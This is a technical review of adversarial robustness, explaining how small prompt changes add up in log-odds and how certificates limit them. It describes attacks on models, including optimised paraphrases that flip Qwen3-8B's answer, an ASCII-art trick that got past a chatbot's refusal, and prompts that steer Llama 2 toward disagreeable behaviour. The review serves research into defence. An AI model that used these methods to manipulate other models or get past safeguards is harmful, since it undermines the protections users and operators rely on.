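# Linear accumulation of small prompt changes and robustness guarantees for language models

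## Background: prompts, log-odds and robustness guarantees

A machine-learning model is robust if its output stays the same when its input changes in ways that should not matter. Much of the theory of robustness was developed for image classifiers, which assign a label such as "cat" to a photograph. An attacker can often make a classifier choose the wrong label by changing many pixels, each by an amount too small to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed this weakness to the networks' nearly linear response to their inputs, which lets many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. Words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, but they can be misspelled or replaced with synonyms. This raises the questions of whether many such harmless-looking changes to a language model's input add up as pixel changes do,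 and whether anyone can prove a limit on their combined effect.

*Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) gives an example in which paraphrasing irrelevant text reversed a language model's likely answer. The model was Qwen3-8B, which is freely downloadable and made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Each of two prompts contained six sentences about a woman out walking, followed by the unrelated question "Is it right to cause one harm if it prevents five greater harms?" The second prompt kept the question word for word but replaced every sentence of the story with a paraphrase selected by computer for its effect. For instance, "She breathed deeply and let herself relax" became "She drew in a long breath and set herself at ease". The model gave "yes" a probability of 6.0% with the original story and 99.93% with the paraphrased one.

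### From text to probabilities

The first step in language modeling is to cut the text into tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*. A language model then assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far. Qwen3 models have a fixed vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The vocabulary is built by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes (in plain English text, one byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark) and merges sequences that often occur together. Common English words therefore tend to be single tokens, while rare words are split into several. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports an average of 4.35 bytes per token in English for a more recent Qwen model. "The" and "the" can be different tokens, and a typo that a reader barely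 notices may replace one common token with two or three unrelated ones.

The model then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that it learned in training. These vectors pass through a stack of layers (36 in Qwen3-8B), and each layer updates every token's vector based on the tokens before it. The vectors inside the network are called activations. By the last layer, the vector at the end of the prompt can contain some information about everything earlier in the prompt, including how the story was worded.

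The model uses that final vector to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so that the results sum to one. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of only four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A researcher can measure the model's leaning on a yes-or-no question by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token.

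### Log-odds

The odds of one answer against another are its probability divided by the other's, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Softmax's division by the total cancels out in the ratio, so the log-odds of two tokens are the difference between their scores. In the toy example, the log-odds of "all" against "the" are 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. Log-odds are measured in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the two answers' probabilities sum to 1 and the first has probability p, its log-odds against the second are ln(p / (1 − p)).

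| Probability of "yes" | Odds of "yes" to "no" | Log-odds (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | about 1 to 16 | −2.75 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 99.93% | about 1,430 to 1 | +7.26 |

The reworded story thus moved Qwen3-8B by 10 nats, which multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 22,000.

Probabilities are a poor scale for adding up effects. For illustration, if each of the six paraphrases contributed an equal share of the 10 nats, about 1.67, the probability of "yes" would climb from 6% to 25%, then to 64%, 91%, 98%, 99.6% and finally 99.93%. The same change in log-odds raises the probability by 19 percentage points at the first step, 39 at the second and a third of a point at the last. Adding the first paraphrase's 19 points six times to the starting 6% would predict a probability of about 120%.

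The sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), is an S-shaped function that converts log-odds z back into probability. Jurafsky and Martin describe it as nearly linear around zero and flat towards the ends. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that its steepest slope is exactly 1/4, so a change of one nat can never move a probability by more than 25 percentage points. Near 0% or 100%, it moves the probability far less. A prompt can therefore shift a model's log-odds by several nats without visibly changing its answers, but leave the model much closer to the point where another small change would flip them.

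There is also a reason from probability theory to expect addition on this scale. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, says that the log-odds after seeing some evidence equal the log-odds before it plus a term for the evidence. Independent pieces of evidence each add their own term. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a version of this idea, mainly on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They put up to 128 question-and-answer examples in the prompt, all in keeping with some persona such as a narcissist, and they also "steered" the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations. Their formula for the log-odds of a persona-matching answer was

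log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

where m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and the other four quantities are constants fitted to the data. Across five personas, its predictions correlated at 0.98 with probabilities held back from the fitting.

That is good evidence that two quite different influences can add in log-odds, but it doesn't settle whether changes to the wording of the walking story add too. The exponent 1 − α means that later examples count for less than earlier ones, so the effect of steering adds to that of the examples, but the effects of successive examples don't simply add to each other. The researchers also fitted averages over many questions rather than single prompts. And a narcissist's earlier answers are evidence about what the next answer will be, while a paraphrase of a walk in the morning air is not. Effects can add in log-odds without producing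 probabilities below 0 or above 1, but whether the effects of wording do add has to be measured.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues stress that the alteration is chosen to be the worst available rather than made at random. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces early cases to spam filters in 2004 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, so adversarial text predates the well-known adversarial images.

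The walking story fits the definition only loosely, because the moral question has no plainly wrong answer and so neither prompt produces a clear mistake. The problem is that two prompts with the same meaning get opposite answers. For much of what people ask language models, this kind of consistency is the only standard available for judging the answers.

To prove that a model is robust to slight changes in its input, we must first put a number on "slight". If the input is a vector, the change is also a vector, and there are several ways to measure its size.

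| Measure | What it records | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change (ℓ∞ norm) | the biggest change to any one coordinate | images, activations |
| Euclidean length (ℓ2 norm) | the square root of the sum of squared changes | images, activations |
| Number of changes (ℓ0) | how many coordinates changed, by any amount | a few altered pixels; replaced words |
| Edit distance | the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other | text |

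These measures can differ greatly. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. If every number rises by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, the largest change is 0.004, the Euclidean length is about 1.5 and the number of changes is 150,528. If instead a single number moves from 0 to 1, all three measures equal 1. A small limit on the largest change permits the first alteration and forbids the second, while a small limit on the count does the reverse. For images, Goodfellow and colleagues give a natural justification for using the largest change, which is that a sensible classifier should not react if no number moves by more than the precision of the file.

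Text has no such threshold. NIST names two difficulties. Text is discrete, so it can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps, and an altered text has to keep its meaning. Counting replaced words or edited characters deals with the first difficulty. The second is harder, because the number of edits doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. Replacing one letter turns "she is now safe" into "she is not safe", while "She drew in a long breath and set herself at ease" is dozens of edits away from the sentence it paraphrases. NIST gives a more extreme case. Attackers drew a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and the chatbot complied with the request containing the drawing after refusing the one containing the plain word, though both meant the same thing to a human reader.

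Many methods measure changes to a prompt by the Euclidean distance between token vectors. But most points in that vector space correspond to no token, so a limit on this distance covers many inputs that nobody could type. It may also exclude an ordinary synonym whose vector is far from the original word's.

### Tests, certificates and averages

A model has empirical robustness if it withstands the attacks that people have tried on it. Most published defences offer this kind of robustness, but an attack may fail only because the attacker searched badly. These defences have a poor record. NIST recounts that Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented 13 defences by designing a new attack for each.

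A certificate is a proof that, for a given input x, the model gives the same answer on every input x′ within a distance r of x. If the proof is sound, no attack within that distance can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The largest r for which the proof holds is the certified radius. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest change that alters the answer, and a certificate gives a lower bound. For example, if an attack succeeds with five edited characters and a certificate holds for one, the smallest number of edits that changes the answer is between two and five.

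A robustness guarantee covers only one input, one way of measuring distance and one property of the output, usually which answer ranks first. It doesn't show that the answer is right, since a model that outputs "yes" for every input is perfectly robust.

A certificate is also a claim about the worst case rather than the average. In a longer version of the walking story, Boix-Adsera and Tessler used twenty sentences with ten wordings each, which makes 10^20 possible prompts. If 99.9% of them left the model's answer unchanged, a test on a few thousand random prompts would make the model look very steady, but 10^17 prompts would still change the answer. The average is the right measure for ordinary users, who don't choose their phrasing to cause trouble, but it is nearly useless against someone who can search through the wordings.

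### What "linear" can mean

The word "linear" turns up throughout this subject with three different meanings, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

In the image literature, "linear" usually means linear in the coordinates of a vector. The output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so doubling a change to the inputs doubles its effect, whatever the starting point. The coordinates may be pixels, as in the 2014 explanation, or activations inside a language model. When Bigelow and colleagues steered Llama, the log-odds rose roughly in proportion to the strength of the added vector within a moderate range, but stopped doing so when the vector became too large.

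When researchers call the effects of prompt changes linear, they often mean that the effects of separate wording choices add. A prompt has slots, such as the six sentences of the story, and each slot has several possible fillings. An additive model predicts the log-odds as a constant plus one number per slot, which depends only on that slot's filling. The numbers can come from an arbitrary look-up table, so this definition requires no vectors or notion of a small step.

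The remaining sense is that a gradient predicts the change well. The gradient lists the slope of the output with respect to each input coordinate at one point. Multiplying each slope by the change in its coordinate and adding the results gives a first-order approximation of the effect. This approximation is very accurate for small enough steps on a smooth function but can be useless for large ones. Replacing a token changes one vector to another in a single jump that cannot be made small.

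If a model's log-odds were exactly linear in the vectors representing the input tokens, and each replacement left the other tokens unchanged, the other two properties would follow. Neither of those two implies the other. A model that looked up a separate number for every paraphrase and added the six results would be perfectly additive, yet its gradient at one paraphrase might not help predict its output at another. Conversely, for the product of two inputs, x₁ times x₂, the gradient predicts the effect of tiny steps very well, but the effect of changing x₁ depends on x₂, so no sum of separate contributions can reproduce the product. An attack that relies on gradients can therefore fail against a language model even when the effects of wording changes add up almost perfectly.

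## The linear explanation of adversarial images and the tests of it

When Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial images in 2013, researchers first suspected that deep networks were vulnerable because they were too nonlinear. In this explanation, there are tiny pockets of images that the network misclassifies, scattered so finely that almost every image has one next to it, much as every number has fractions arbitrarily close to it. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed instead that the networks are too linear, pointing out that far simpler models, which only take a weighted sum of the pixels, have the same weakness.

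### The arithmetic of small changes

Write a linear classifier's score, the weighted sum of its n input numbers, as w·x. Suppose an attacker may change each input number by at most ε. If η is the list of changes, the score moves by w·η. The attacker does best by raising every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every input that has a negative weight by ε, so that η = ε·sign(w). Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total is

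shift = ε·(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·m·n

where m is the mean size of a weight. The limit ε stays the same however large the image is, but the shift grows in proportion to n.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 input numbers. In an attack on Google's image classifier GoogLeNet, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007, which on that network's input scale is about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. If we assume a mean weight of 0.01, each input number adds 0.00007 to the shift, and together they add 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the score is the log-odds of an answer, measured in nats, a shift of that size can raise a model's confidence in the answer from 0.5% to 99.5%.

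If the changes are just as large but their signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. The sum of n random steps of equal size typically grows with the square root of n, which here is 388, so the typical shift is 0.007 × 0.01 × 388, or about 0.03 in either direction. A shift of even one nat would be about 37 times the typical one, which in practice never happens. A classifier can therefore be almost unaffected by random noise and still be easily fooled by an attacker's changes of the same size.

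The attacker doesn't need to get every sign right. If 55% of the signs match those of the weights and 45% oppose them, the shift is a tenth of the maximum, or about 1.05 nats, which is still nearly forty times the typical random shift. For this reason, Goodfellow and colleagues expected adversarial examples to fill broad regions of the input space rather than small pockets.

With two classes, the attack on a linear classifier changes the answer if the shift, ε·m·n, is larger than the margin, which is the distance between the score and the threshold. If the shift is smaller, no change within the limit can succeed, so for a linear model the same formula gives both the best attack and a certificate.

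### The fast gradient sign method

Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges, because such networks are easier to train. The popular ReLU unit, for example, passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that an attack designed for linear models would therefore work on deep networks too. A deep network has no single list of pixel weights, so they used the gradient of the cost J, the quantity that training tries to reduce and that rises as the network becomes less sure of the correct label y:

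η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation per image and no search.

Its early results came mostly from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits stored as 28 by 28 pixel images with pixel values from 0 to 1. At ε = 0.25, a softmax classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the attacked digits. A maxout network, a deep network built from linear pieces, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Changes of this size are plainly visible, but people can still read the digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, another maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the attacked images at ε = 0.1.

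The method was also fast enough to use during training. In what is called adversarial training, the researchers trained a maxout network on an equal mix of ordinary digits and digits newly altered by the attack. Its error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random changes of plus or minus ε left that rate at 86.2% because, as the arithmetic above shows, random changes almost never produce a hard example.

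Goodfellow and colleagues also wanted to explain why an image that fools one network often fools others. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, they should make the same mistakes. The researchers tested two simpler models, a softmax classifier and a radial basis function network, on digits designed to fool the maxout network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The radial basis function network responds only to inputs near particular points, so it behaves much less linearly. When it and the maxout network were both wrong, they agreed 54.3% of the time.

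All of this fits the linear explanation, but the attack's success doesn't prove it, because small enough gradient steps work on any smooth function, linear or not. The attack can also succeed with a poor gradient, as long as somewhat more than half of the signs are right. Later tests were more direct.

### Dimension, margin and the tilt of the boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that a shift growing with n gives the attack no advantage if the score w·x grows just as fast, which it does when the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as the image gets larger. They tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and training a linear classifier at each size to tell 3s from 7s. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took a change of Euclidean length 4.6 for the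 small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, even though the large images had more than fifty times as many pixels.

The test slightly favors the classifier. An enlarged digit repeats the same information in more pixels, so the margin keeps pace with the attack, whereas larger photographs also contain new detail. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compared image datasets of widely varying sizes on several kinds of network and consistently found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as the dimension rose. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks. Dimension seems to matter in practice, but the formula can't explain why unless we know how m and the margin change with n.

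Tanay and Griffin also constructed a case in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image had 100 by 100 pixels. The left half was random noise, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the pixels on the right about equally. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker has to change every pixel on the right by 0.5, which would make the image look halfway between the classes to a person too. A change of 0.007 per pixel covers only 1.4% of that distance, however many pixels there are.

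Tanay and Griffin attributed adversarial images to the tilt of the decision boundary rather than to linearity. If images are points on a sheet of paper and a line separates two classes, a flat boundary through that line can stand upright or lean until it almost touches the paper. Both boundaries divide the points the same way, but the leaning one passes very close to every point, so a small step off the paper is enough to cross it. Real images are somewhat like points on the sheet, because they vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others.

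Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt as the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the average images of the two classes. They calculated that if the variance in the thin direction is a millionth of that in the other direction, tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of the points. By the same geometry, this tilt brings the boundary about six times closer to the points.

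They then replaced 5% of the black and white images with pure noise. A classifier with suitable regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting stray examples, had a tilt of about 3 degrees and was hard to fool. Without regularisation, the classifier fitted the noise images perfectly, its tilt rose to about 87 degrees, and barely visible speckle flipped its answers. Both classifiers were linear and had 10,000 inputs, so neither linearity nor dimension can explain the difference.

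This is strong evidence about linear classifiers, but Tanay and Griffin only conjectured that adversarial examples in deep networks also come from a kind of tilting caused by overfitting. Later work gives reasons to doubt this. For example, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Stutz and colleagues that some adversarial images lie on the sheet, among the images that the natural data could contain.

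### Counting the bends along an attack

A ReLU network is made up of linear pieces joined at bends, so we can directly check how close to linear it is. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, wrote an algorithm that finds every bend along a straight line between two images, and applied it to the line from an ordinary image to its fast-gradient-sign version. If the network were linear in this region, the whole line would lie within one piece.

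Instead the line crossed many pieces. It also crossed more pieces than a line of the same length in a random direction, with a median ratio of 1.36 for normally trained networks on one of the datasets. The number of pieces is weak evidence against linearity by itself, because neighbouring pieces could have almost the same slope. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the rest of the line, and found an average error of more than 250%. They concluded that the basic assumption of the linear explanation was false.

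The tests refuted the strict form of the linear explanation, in which the network acts as a single weighted sum all the way from the image to its altered copy. A looser form can survive, because the attack uses only the signs of the gradient, and most of those can be right even when the sizes are badly wrong. But the looser form explains much less, because it accounts for why the attack moves the score in the intended direction but can't be used to predict how far the score will move by adding up the effects of the separate pixels.

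They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance than ordinary ones, which fits poorly with the claim that networks are "too linear". The ε·m·n formula suggests an explanation. Vulnerability depends on how steep the function is relative to the margin, so even a perfectly linear function is hard to attack if its weights are small.

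### Faint patterns that predict the label

None of this explains why networks are steep in directions that look meaningless to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of those directions contain real information about the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker changes every image in the worst permitted way. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. An example might be a faint texture that is more common in pictures of frogs but that an attacker can add or remove without anyone noticing.

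In their main experiment, they trained a network on only such patterns. They took each training image in CIFAR-10, picked a target class, and altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image with the target class, so the new training set looked mislabelled to a person. Finally, they trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

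With randomly chosen targets, the network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, the target depended on the original class. Every dog, for example, was labelled "frog", so relying on the visible content would always give a wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

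The network could only have learned to recognise real frogs from the altered dogs if the alterations contained something true of frogs, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples are merely a result of overfitting. The result is consistent with Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that small changes add up, because the formal model that Ilyas and colleagues use also treats a classifier as a weighted sum, in which small changes to many faint features can accumulate. The two groups disagree about the cause, which Goodfellow and colleagues take to be the network's linearity and Ilyas and colleagues take to be training that rewards any predictive pattern, however fragile. Ilyas and colleagues also note that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

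If networks are vulnerable to attack because of their training data, cleaning the data should help. Ilyas and colleagues made a version of the training set that kept mainly the features used by a robust network, and ordinary training on it produced a network with some resistance to attack. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the network classified 42.2% of attacked images correctly when each colour value could change by at most 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a network trained on the original images. At a limit of 8/255, its accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network that had undergone adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues found that the network had gone back to relying on fragile features despite being trained on the cleaned images.

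They also found attacks that fooled one network but barely affected others trained the same way. For each network they attacked, they trained four more from different random starting points. A pattern that is in the data should affect all five. At a limit of 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks moved the other four by less than a tenth of the usual difference between images of two classes. At 8/255, the share was 0.2%. So the smallest attacks often exploit quirks of a single network, while larger ones almost always exploit patterns that the networks share. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such a mixture, saying that their findings did not rule out other causes.

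### Superposition

In a more recent account, the small changes add up in a network's activations. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activation space. A space of 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. A network can represent more features than that by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is known as superposition. This overlap causes interference, because each active feature also slightly activates every feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

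Interference does little harm on normal inputs, where only a few features are active at once and the network can learn to ignore small activations. But an attacker can activate many features together. Suppose 99 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.2, and the attacker changes each of them by 0.02 in whichever direction helps. Each change adds only 0.004 to the target, but together they add about 0.4. This is the ε·m·n argument again, with features instead of pixels and overlaps instead of weights. It would also explain why adversarial changes look like noise, since most of the features involved have nothing to do with the target.

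Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy models that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then try to reconstruct them. The rarer each feature is in the data, the more features a model packs into the same space. Across 30 models, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped at the point where features settle into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training in turn reduced superposition, and in one comparison the average interference in the ordinary model was about twice that in the robust one. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that making features rarer also changes the test data, but they argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it.

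Because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network, that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. They estimated superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the activations from a few features at a time. Its errors were smaller on the more robust versions, which suggests that these had less superposition. Attacked images also activated two to four times as many features as clean ones after the third block of layers.

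The ResNet18 results fit the theory but are much weaker evidence than the toy models. Adversarial training might make activations easier to reconstruct for some reason other than reduced superposition. The experiment also changed robustness and measured superposition, so it didn't test the theory's claim that changing superposition alters robustness. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't say how much of the vulnerability of real networks superposition explains.

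### How much of the linear explanation survives

High-dimensional linearity alone can produce adversarial examples in a plain weighted sum, as long as the sum's margins are smaller than ε·m·n. The black and white images don't meet that condition. Showing that linearity is the main cause in deep networks is much harder, because it requires varying a network's linearity while keeping everything else the same.

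Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, came closest to such an experiment. They trained otherwise identical MNIST networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and attacked them all with the fast gradient sign method. As the attacks grew stronger, the accuracy curves kept crossing, so no amount of weight decay was consistently the most robust, but the networks differed clearly in their confidence. Li and colleagues concluded that linearity contributes to high confidence in wrong answers, but that the accuracy curves alone don't show that it directly causes the errors. Even this conclusion is too strong for the experiment, because weight decay shrinks a network's weights without necessarily making the network less linear.

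Linearity therefore remains unproven as the main cause of adversarial images. The dimension argument needs separate tests for language models, which researchers have run by attacking tokens and activations. The gap between aligned and random changes is better established. It follows from addition alone, so it would appear in any image or text model in which the effects of many small changes add up.

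## When the same arithmetic applies to text

Aligned changes should outweigh random ones in text, as they do in images, if the prompt has many slots that someone can fill independently, the effects of the fillings add in log-odds, and whoever chooses the fillings knows which way each one pushes the answer.

Real prompts meet these conditions only roughly. Someone paraphrasing the walking story can reword each sentence almost independently, but changing "she" to "he" in one sentence would force the same change in the others. Effects also don't add when one word changes the effect of another. In a film review, replacing "good" with "bad" worsens the verdict in "The acting was very good" but improves it in "The acting was not good", so no single number can describe the replacement's effect.

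If the effects add, a chooser may need only a few thousand test prompts to estimate them. An additive model of all 10^20 versions of the twenty-sentence story has only 181 unknown numbers: a constant, plus nine for each sentence, since one of the ten wordings serves as the baseline. If every combination of wordings had its own unrelated effect, no feasible amount of testing would find the most extreme one.

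### Few slots and large steps

A prompt usually has tens or hundreds of slots, compared with about 150,000 input numbers in a photograph, so each change needs a larger effect to produce the same total. The six paraphrases in the walking story contributed an average of 1.67 nats, while each input number in the earlier image example contributed 0.00007. Text also has no smallest possible change, and two replacements that look equally slight to a reader can have very different effects.

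### The ratio of chosen to random prompts

The calculation below is original to this report and estimates how much a chooser gains over chance with so few slots. Suppose a prompt has L slots with M options each, and the options' effects are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of s nats. Suppose also that the effects add exactly and that the chooser knows them all.

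If someone fills the slots at random, the variances of the slots add, so the log-odds have a standard deviation of s√L. A chooser who takes the best option in every slot gains c·s per slot on average, where c is the expected maximum of M draws from a standard normal distribution. The top prompt then lies c·s·L above the average prompt, and the bottom prompt lies equally far below it:

gap between the extreme prompts = 2·c·s·L

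gap ÷ random standard deviation = 2·c·√L

For text, the shift is c·s·L instead of ε·m·n. It can change the answer if it is larger than the average prompt's distance from even odds.

The formula applies directly to the templates Boix-Adsera and Tessler used, which came in three sizes: a story with ten paraphrases of each sentence, the same story with six typo variants of each sentence, and a block of technical metadata with six values for each field.

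| Template | Slots (L) | Options (M) | Possible prompts | c | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 20 | 10 | 10^20 | 1.54 | about 14 |
| Typos | 20 | 6 | 3.7 × 10^15 | 1.27 | about 11 |
| Metadata | 12 | 6 | 2.2 × 10^9 | 1.27 | about 9 |

The ratio that they measured averaged about 10 over all their settings.

The aligned shift was 388 times the typical random shift for the image, but only about 7 times for the paraphrases. That is half the ratio in the table, because the table's ratio uses the full distance between the two extremes. Random tests should therefore detect a vulnerable language model more easily than a vulnerable image classifier. If the extreme paraphrases are 10 nats apart, random ones have a standard deviation of about 0.7 nats, enough to move a probability from 50% to 67%. The typical random shift in the image example was only 0.03 nats.

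Random testing would still miss the worst cases. The highest of 10,000 random prompts would typically be about 3.9 standard deviations, or 2.8 nats, above the average, while the top prompt is 5 nats above it. The chooser needs only small effects to reach the top prompt. The best and worst wordings of each sentence differ by half a nat on average, which on its own would move a probability from 50% to 62%.

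The result doesn't depend much on assuming a normal distribution. The highest and lowest of M values are always at least 2 and at most √(2M) standard deviations apart, so if every slot has the same spread, the ratio for the paraphrases is between 8.9 and 20. The formula gives slightly low values because M draws vary a little less than the distribution they come from. Correcting for this adds about 5% with ten options and 10% with six.

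Unequal spread among the slots matters more. If one of the twelve metadata fields had five times the spread of each of the others, the ratio would fall from about 9 to about 7. Imperfect knowledge of the effects also reduces the gap. If a chooser's estimates correlate at 0.5 with the true effects, the gap is halved on average, though it may still be several times the random standard deviation.

A large ratio also does not guarantee a large gap in nats. If doubling the number of sentences halved the effect of each, the gap would stay the same while the random variation shrank, so the ratio would rise even though the chooser gained nothing. Tanay and Griffin's objection to the dimension argument for images therefore applies to text too.

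### Prompts as evidence about a hidden source

The calculation assumes that effects add. One theory of why they might starts from the fact that a model's training text comes from many kinds of writer. A model can predict the next word better if it infers what kind of writer produced the words so far. With two possible sources, A and B, Bayes' rule gives

log-odds of A after the prompt = log-odds of A before it + Σ ln(P_A(sentence) / P_B(sentence))

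where each sentence's probability takes the earlier sentences as given. Each term in the sum is a log-likelihood ratio. A sentence about the morning air can contribute to it without any bearing on the question that follows, as long as its wording is a little more typical of one source than of the other.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, used this sum to argue that prompts can bring out any behaviour that training has made rare but not eliminated. They write the model's probability distribution over texts as a mixture:

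P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1. The theorem assumes that the average score of P₋ never rises above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. It also assumes that sentences drawn from P₋ favour P₋ over P₊ by more than β nats each on average. Then for any tolerance t, some prompt of

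(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/t) + ln 4)

sentences brings the average score of the whole model below γ + t.

The term ln(1/α) is roughly the head start of the good component, and each sentence of the prompt removes β nats of it. Making a behaviour a thousand times rarer therefore adds only 6.9 nats to it. From experiments on Meta's Llama 2 models, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives two sentences when ln(1/α) is 18 and β is 20, and seven when ln(1/α) is 30 and β is 5. In the second case, the bad component starts with a weight of about one in ten trillion.

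To test the mechanism, they fine-tuned a copy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to be disagreeable and gave the original model sentences sampled from the copy. The original's outputs converged on the copy's, and its behaviour turned negative after about three sentences, close to the length they had calculated from the fitted values. Starting the prompt with a standard instruction to be helpful delayed the change by about one sentence. Such a delay is expected if the contributions add, because text typical of P₊ contributes terms of the opposite sign.

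Any distribution can be written as a mixture, so the theorem depends mainly on its condition on β, and nobody can extract the two components from a real model to check that condition. The disagreeable copy is a stand-in that the researchers had trained to be different. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their guarantee covers only the next sentence of output. A constant β conflicts with the finding of Bigelow and colleagues that later examples in a prompt count for less than earlier ones, but Wolf and colleagues extend the argument to a β that declines as a power of the prompt's length.

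The theory is harder to apply to harmless wording. The sentences in the Llama experiment openly displayed the behaviour they elicited, and each supplied many nats of evidence, while a paraphrase would supply very little. The theory also predicts that evidence adds in the log-odds of the source, not in the log-odds of the answer. Suppose source A answers "yes" 95% of the time and source B 5% of the time. Starting from even odds between the sources, the first 3 nats of evidence for A raise the log-odds of "yes" by 2.3 nats, but the next 3 raise them by only 0.6. However much evidence accumulates, the probability of "yes" can't exceed 95%.

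If paraphrases changed only the model's estimate of its source, the walking story would require one source that says "yes" at most 6% of the time and another that says it at least 99.93% of the time. Few kinds of writer can be that uniform about a moral dilemma. Inference about sources may explain why irrelevant wording has any effect, but this simple version does not easily explain effects that keep adding up across 10 nats.

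### Log-probabilities as inner products

A different theory makes no reference to writers. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, consider a vast table with a row for every possible prompt h, a column for every possible continuation f, and the log-probability of f after h in each cell. They found evidence that a much simpler formula can approximate the table:

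ln P(f | h) ≈ φ(h)·ψ(f)

Here φ(h) and ψ(f) are lists of d numbers, where φ(h) depends only on the prompt and ψ(f) only on the continuation. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A table with this property has rank at most d. The architecture produces this structure automatically for a single next token, because the model scores each token by taking the dot product of its final vector and a fixed vector for that token. Golowich and colleagues asked whether the structure also holds for longer continuations.

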